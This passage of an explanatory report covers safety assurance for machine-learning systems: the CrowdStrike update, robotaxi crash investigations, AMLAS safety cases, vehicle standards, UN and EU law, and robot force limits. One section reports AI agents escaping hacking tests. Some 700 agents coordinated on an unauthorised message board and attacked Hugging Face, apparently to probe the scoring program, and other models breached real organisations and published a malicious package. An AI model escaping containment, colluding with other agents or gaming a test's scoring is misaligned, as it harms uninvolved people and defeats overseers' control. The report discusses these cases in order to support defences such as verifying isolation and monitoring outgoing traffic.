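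An ordinary program with this fault would have crashed alone. Falcon crashed the whole computer because it runs in the innermost part of the operating system, where it can monitor everything. It also starts early, so that malware can't start first. These privileges help it stop attacks but make its faults more dangerous. A learned detector that needs frequent retraining is likely to have similar privileges and to receive its updates just as quickly. If a retrained model mistook a vital Windows file for malware and removed it from every computer at once, the result could be similar.

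Installing the rules on a single ordinary computer would have revealed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, in which a small group of machines receives an update first. Staging works very well for a fault that crashes every machine, but less well for a rare one. If an update crashes one machine in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 machines has about a 10 percent chance of revealing the fault. Each stage also delays protection against the newest attacks for the remaining customers, so a defender has to weigh the risk of a faulty update against the risk of delay.

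### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

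METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour in a separate investigation published that August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, the agents were pursuing a good score, and Hugging Face became a target because the test gave them a reason to look there.

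On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency's report on the disclosure, one of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

In all of these cases the learned part did roughly what a hacking test asks for, but to the wrong machines. The isolation around it failed, and the testers had assumed that isolation without verifying it well enough. Verification can begin with a simple program that runs inside the test environment and tries to reach outside addresses and other agents' files. Every successful attempt reveals a gap. The program must run again after each change to the environment. Even then it can't prove isolation, since a capable agent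 may find a route that the program doesn't try. The testers therefore also need to watch outgoing traffic from a separate system and cut the connection automatically if anything unexpected appears.

An agent with real hacking skills can reach systems outside its test and harm people who never agreed to take part and do not know the test is happening. Cutting every network connection would reduce this danger, but it would also make the test less realistic, because agents doing a defender's work look up new vulnerabilities and install software. A local copy of the necessary websites and packages preserves some of that realism without an open connection.

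### How much a single case can prove

One well-documented failure can refute a claim that something cannot happen. It can also establish a mechanism, such as the discarded positions in Tempe, that other developers can look for in their own software before another person dies. It cannot show how often such failures happen, and neither can a collection of cases, because some failures are more likely to reach investigators than others. Austin's school buses, for example, carry cameras that record passing cars. A city with the same robotaxis but no cameras on its buses might report no violations.

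Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. The Cruise car lost track of a pedestrian shortly before it hit her, but making cars brake whenever this happens could cause many needless stops. If a car lost track of a pedestrian once every 50 miles, and this preceded a collision once in a million miles, the car would brake 20,000 times for every collision it might prevent. Some of those stops would cause crashes of their own. False alarms are therefore a real problem, although Uber's one-second delay was a bad solution. Measuring how often a warning sign is a false alarm requires records of uneventful driving.

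It is also hard to decide what to compare the system with. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo stated that the car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6, and that its peer-reviewed model predicts an impact at about 14 mph for a fully attentive human driver. This comparison starts both drivers at the same speed, but a careful person might have been driving more slowly past a school at that hour. Blad notes that federal investigators are examining how the car is meant to behave in such places. Koopman reads Exponent's report as comparing the Cruise car sometimes with a highly capable robot, sometimes with an immature one and sometimes with a reasonable human driver.

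Who controls the evidence also matters. NTSB obtained a comprehensive data set from Uber, checked the speeds against Volvo's recorders and published the result. In the Cruise case, the public version of Exponent's report is partly redacted, and Quinn Emanuel interviewed only employees and contractors. Both firms treated safety engineering recommendations as outside their remit. Koopman advises readers to assume that the two reports present Cruise in the most favourable light. Even so, the reports include the admission about the attentive human driver and the details of the ignored camera images, which are more credible because Cruise paid for the reports.

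## Safety cases, standards and law

Engineers who write a safety case start from a claim, such as "this car handles stop signs safely enough in this city", and work out what must be true for it to hold. They then look for evidence on each point, which may be a proof, a test result or an operating record. Regulators of nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases.

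AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, applies this approach to learned components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six stages and applies them to a camera system that recognises stop signs. The resulting argument is a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Whoever writes the safety case also records the assumptions behind each claim, so a reader can tell when the claim no longer applies.

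### From a stop sign to a test score

In the first stage, which involves no machine learning, engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and estimate how many it will encounter. They use these figures, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance to derive requirements for the object detector. In the example, the detector must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Reports of a sign that isn't there must occur in fewer than 1 percent of frames.

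These numbers make sense only in the context of the whole car. At 30 frames per second, a false detection in 1 percent of frames means about 18 false stop signs a minute. A car that braked for each of them would be dangerous, so the decision software has to wait until the detector reports a sign in several consecutive frames. If it waits for three and the errors are independent, the car makes a false stop about once every nine hours. But neighbouring frames are almost identical, so if the detector mistakes a red advertising board for a stop sign in one frame, it will probably do the same in the next two.

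The 95 percent requirement needs similar care. A car at 50 km/h covers the 80 metres in under six seconds, or about 170 frames, and missing eight of them still leaves plenty in which to detect the sign. But a detector that never detects one sign in twenty, because a branch hides part of it, also reaches 95 percent if the tester averages over all signs.

In the second stage, the engineers turn these requirements into something they can measure. Paterson and colleagues choose *mean average precision*, a common score that combines how many real signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. They require at least 0.90. Because the score combines the three requirements, a model could reach 0.90 and still violate one of them, so the developer has to justify the threshold. The model must also reach the threshold in rain, fog, glare and darkness,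 and on damaged or partly hidden signs. The example has four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for darkness, damage and how much of the sign is hidden, which makes 1,728 combinations.

The third stage concerns the data, which should include every realistic combination of conditions. In the example, the images come from Germany, although the car will drive in Britain. The developers remove images of signs that British roads don't have, and add artificial rain because too few images show heavy rain. An assessor might also ask about the position of the signs, since they usually stand on the left of the road in Britain and on the right in Germany.

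The developers then train many candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and select one. In the fifth stage, they test it on *verification data*, which must have played no part in development and should include especially difficult cases. In an illustration by Paterson and colleagues, the score drops below 0.90 once simulated fog exceeds a level of 0.5. The safety case then needs evidence that fog in normal operation stays below that level, which requires working out what 0.5 means in metres of visibility.

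In the last stage, the developers move the model into the vehicle. They may have to compress it to run on the car's computer, so they repeat the tests there. They also plan how to monitor the model in use.

A benchmark score enters this argument mainly in the fifth stage, as evidence that the model meets its requirement on the test images. To conclude that the car handles stop signs safely, the developer has to support several further claims:

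- A model that reaches the threshold meets the vehicle's safety requirements.
- The test images cover the operational design domain, including its rare combinations of conditions.
- The developers did not tune the model to those images.
- The model works equally well on the car's own computer.
- The rest of the car tolerates the errors that remain.
- The monitoring will reveal when conditions leave the tested range, and the car then has a safe response.

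Researchers have applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, wildfire alerts and sepsis treatment. These studies show that engineers can follow the procedure, but not that it prevents accidents. When clinicians began to use one system for diagnosing prostate cancer, they found that it could give a correct diagnosis but mark the map of the tissue incompletely, a hazard nobody had identified during design. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to set precise safety metrics, justify data requirements and keep the evidence valid over a system's life. AMLAS so far mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before release, so it needs more work before it suits robots that learn by trial and error.

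### Confirmation bias and unmeasured doubt

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long objected that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Her objection is supported by a 2006 accident in which a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

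One reply is to make somebody argue the other side. Some newer methods require a safety case to list *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to answer each one. AMLAS calls for verification data gathered with an "adversarial mindset". Defenders of safety cases also point out that a person filling in a checklist can be just as biased, and that a written argument at least lets outsiders see which assumptions to challenge. These are good replies if the assessor can see the failed tests and refuse approval, but a manufacturer that chooses and pays its own assessor has some influence over both.

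The other main objection is that a safety case doesn't measure how much doubt remains. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident in each of the six claims listed above. In the worst case, the doubts add up, and she can be only 70 percent confident that all six are true. To be 95 percent confident that all six are true, she would need to be more than 99 percent confident in each. Researchers have proposed many ways of calculating overall confidence, but Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed in 2017 that these methods can give implausible results.

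This weakens Zhao and colleagues' shortcut, in which 90 percent confidence before road testing cut the required miles to a quarter. A safety case is the obvious place to justify the 90 percent, but engineers have no agreed way to derive such a number from an argument. Defenders of safety cases reply that the argument is useful without a number because developers can use it to find the weakest claim and test it further. That is true, but regulators still can't use it to decide when they have enough evidence.

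### What the driving standards add

Four documents cover different parts of road vehicle safety. One of them, ISO 26262, deals with harm from malfunctions. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) explains that the standard's risk grades depend on how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well the driver could control it. In a car without a driver, the last factor cannot lower the grade.

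Borg and colleagues list methods that don't suit neural networks, including measuring how much of a program's code the tests have executed. In ordinary software, this measurement can reveal a branch that nobody has tested. But a typical image network runs the same calculations on every picture, so a single photograph of an empty road can execute all of its code.

The National Academies explain that ISO 21448 covers systems that work as intended but meet a situation beyond their abilities, or that people misuse in a foreseeable way. In the Tempe crash, for example, no part of Uber's software was broken, but it failed to allow for a pedestrian away from a crossing. Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues (2022), in *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving*, note that learned systems can create hazards through their interaction with people, even without a malfunction. The complacency of Uber's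 operator was one such hazard.

UL 4600 covers driving without human supervision and requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists topics the case has to address, but sets no minimum mileage or test score. It also requires the developer to track measurements that would show that a claim has become false. For example, if the case assumes the car loses track of a pedestrian less than once in 10,000 miles, the developer has to keep counting these failures after release.

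ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers requirements, data, training, testing and monitoring, so it addresses much of what Salay and Czarnecki found missing from ISO 26262. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary standard that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. None of the four documents is law in itself, but a regulator or customer can require compliance with them.

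### The UN regulation on automated driving

A UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, which will be UN Regulation No. 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). On the usual UN timetable, it would take effect in early 2027. The forum also adopted a parallel *Global Technical Regulation* for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

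According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the parallel text requires a manufacturer to have a *safety management system*, an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case and report on safety after release. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that both drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also emphasises that there is no single performance threshold.

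This approach avoids relying on a fixed set of tests, which would miss situations nobody has thought of, but it makes approval depend heavily on the authority's judgment. The manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and the National Academies say that engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to decide together what risk is acceptable. One authority may accept a safety case that another would reject. Under the UN system, countries that apply a regulation generally recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could apply to the most lenient authority.

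Draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs may reduce such differences. It explains, for instance, how to judge whether a simulator is credible, but adds no obligations. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. That seems fair, since no authority has yet shown how strictly it will assess a safety case under the rules.

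### Where the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act is broader and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI safety components in regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but doesn't set numerical thresholds. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with a backup. If the system keeps learning, they must limit the risk that its own biased outputs distort its later training. The security requirements also cover poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

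The EU has postponed these requirements because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in certain sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A manufacturer that sold a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. If retraining counts as such a change, a developer that retrains its detector every month would lose this exemption.

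Even then, Article 15 will rarely apply directly to cars, robots or malware detectors. The Act puts vehicle law on a separate list of product laws, which are to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". The 2026 amendment moved machinery, which includes most robots, to the same list. Robots that count as toys or medical devices remain directly under the Act. Under recital 55, an explanatory passage in the Act, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components.

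### Contact limits and the Machinery Regulation

Robot engineers have something that the makers of self-driving cars lack, a physical limit that they can measure. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, appeared in a revised edition in 2025. It incorporates an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, which limits how hard a robot may press on different parts of the body. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons if the robot traps the person and 280 newtons if she can move away. The specification also gives a way to turn a force limit F into a speed limit:

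v = F × √((1/m_H + 1/m_R) / k)

Here m_H is the effective mass of the part of the body that the robot hits, m_R is the effective mass of the robot's moving parts, and k is the stiffness of the body part. For the chest, the specification assumes 40 kg and 25,000 newtons per metre. A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg may therefore hit a person's chest at no more than about 0.63 m/s, less than half of walking speed. Pressure limits also apply, so low speed alone doesn't make it acceptable for a robot to carry a knife past someone.

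An arm that stays within these limits need not recognise every person in its way, so a mistake by its camera system matters much less. The limits make the arm slower, which a factory may accept in a shared workspace, but a car limited to 0.63 m/s would be too slow to be useful.

The limits are harder to apply to walking robots. A fixed arm can usually stop safely when its motors lose power, but a walking robot falls over. A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres releases about 600 joules. A blow at the chest limit, by the same formula, involves about 1.6 joules. The person would not absorb all of the energy from the fall, but even 1 percent of it would exceed the limit. ISO has been working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, but does not seem to have published it yet. Meanwhile, a manufacturer has to make its own case for a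 safe way to stop, such as having the robot crouch before the power goes off. ISO 10218 also doesn't cover household robots, which come under ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots.

In the EU, the new Machinery Regulation covers both factory and household robots. It applies from 20 January 2027, corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions. Its original text already requires an outside body to assess machine-learning components that ensure safety and have "self-evolving behaviour". This phrase fits a robot that keeps learning at home better than one whose training ended at the factory. The 2026 amendment requires the European Commission to add requirements like those in the AI Act, and the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes.

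The amendment also clarifies that a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger people or property. A model that stops the arm when someone approaches clearly qualifies, but one that only chooses the neatest way to stack boxes doesn't, unless a bad choice could bring the stack down on somebody. The distinction is difficult to apply to a vision-language-action model, because the same network handles the stacking and much of the collision avoidance.

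Learning that continues during use remains the largest gap. EIC Communities' *Enabling Safe, Trusted, and Autonomous AI in Robotics in Europe*, based on three workshops in 2025, reports that there are no established methods to test or certify how a system that learns in use will behave later. Only 14 people took part, but their conclusion matches the limits of AMLAS. They recommend defined learning periods, supervision and fixed boundaries for the robot's actions. A control barrier function could provide such a boundary, as long as the robot can't change it by learning.

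### Duties for malware detectors

The exclusion in recital 55 makes some sense, because a virus scanner on an office computer rarely puts anyone in physical danger. It is less convincing for a security agent that can shut down the computers controlling a waterworks. Under the amended Act, an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and a recital can't override an article. A court may have to decide whether the exclusion or the definition applies.

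The main duties for security products come from another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks. Manufacturers must assess the risks, sell products without known exploitable weaknesses and provide security updates. They must also limit the harm their products could do to the availability of other devices and networks, which is relevant to faulty updates like CrowdStrike's. The Act classes antivirus software and intrusion detection systems as "important" products, which face stricter assessment. Makers of antivirus software can avoid an outside assessment by following recognised standards, but makers of intrusion detection systems can't. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting, with a first warning within 24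 hours.

These rules cover the security of the product itself. A malware detector could comply with all of them and still miss most new malware, because the Act sets no minimum detection rate. If it did, the malware used in the official test would soon be out of date. Buyers therefore have to judge detection from independent tests and their own records.

The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act both apply to connected products that are high-risk under the AI Act. The European Union has confirmed that such a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. This rule saves manufacturers a second assessment, but it doesn't cover accuracy or robustness against ordinary errors.

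### Whether a public benchmark counts

None of these regimes appears to accept a public benchmark score as sufficient evidence of safety. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, but the article names none. The usual shortcut to showing legal compliance is to follow a *harmonised standard*, a European standard that the EU has officially recognised for a particular law. Authorities then presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Such a standard could one day include a benchmark, but the standards are behind schedule, which is one reason the EU postponed the rules.

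A developer may use a benchmark score in a safety case, but only for a narrow claim. A BRAVO result, for instance, could help show that a segmentation model works in fog and rain. It couldn't easily serve as the final verification in AMLAS. A team that submits several models to a public benchmark learns which changes raise its score, so the benchmark becomes part of development. BRAVO's photographs also come from different cameras than the carmaker's, and often from other countries. ELSA's malware contest has the further problem that its newest apps are from 2022.

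Regulators have good reason not to rely on one public test alone. Volkswagen's diesel software detected the official emissions test and controlled exhaust emissions properly only during that test. Developers can also fit a model to a known test unintentionally, as Fritz warned.

But without common tests, outsiders can hardly compare products, and companies often keep their safety cases confidential. Participants in the EIC workshops found it very difficult to compare the safety of different robot designs and asked for standard metrics. A sensible compromise would be to use public benchmarks as a minimum check. If a model fails to detect most pedestrians in BRAVO's fog images, the carmaker should have to explain why its car is safe in fog or keep it off the road in those conditions. A good score would only remove this particular objection.
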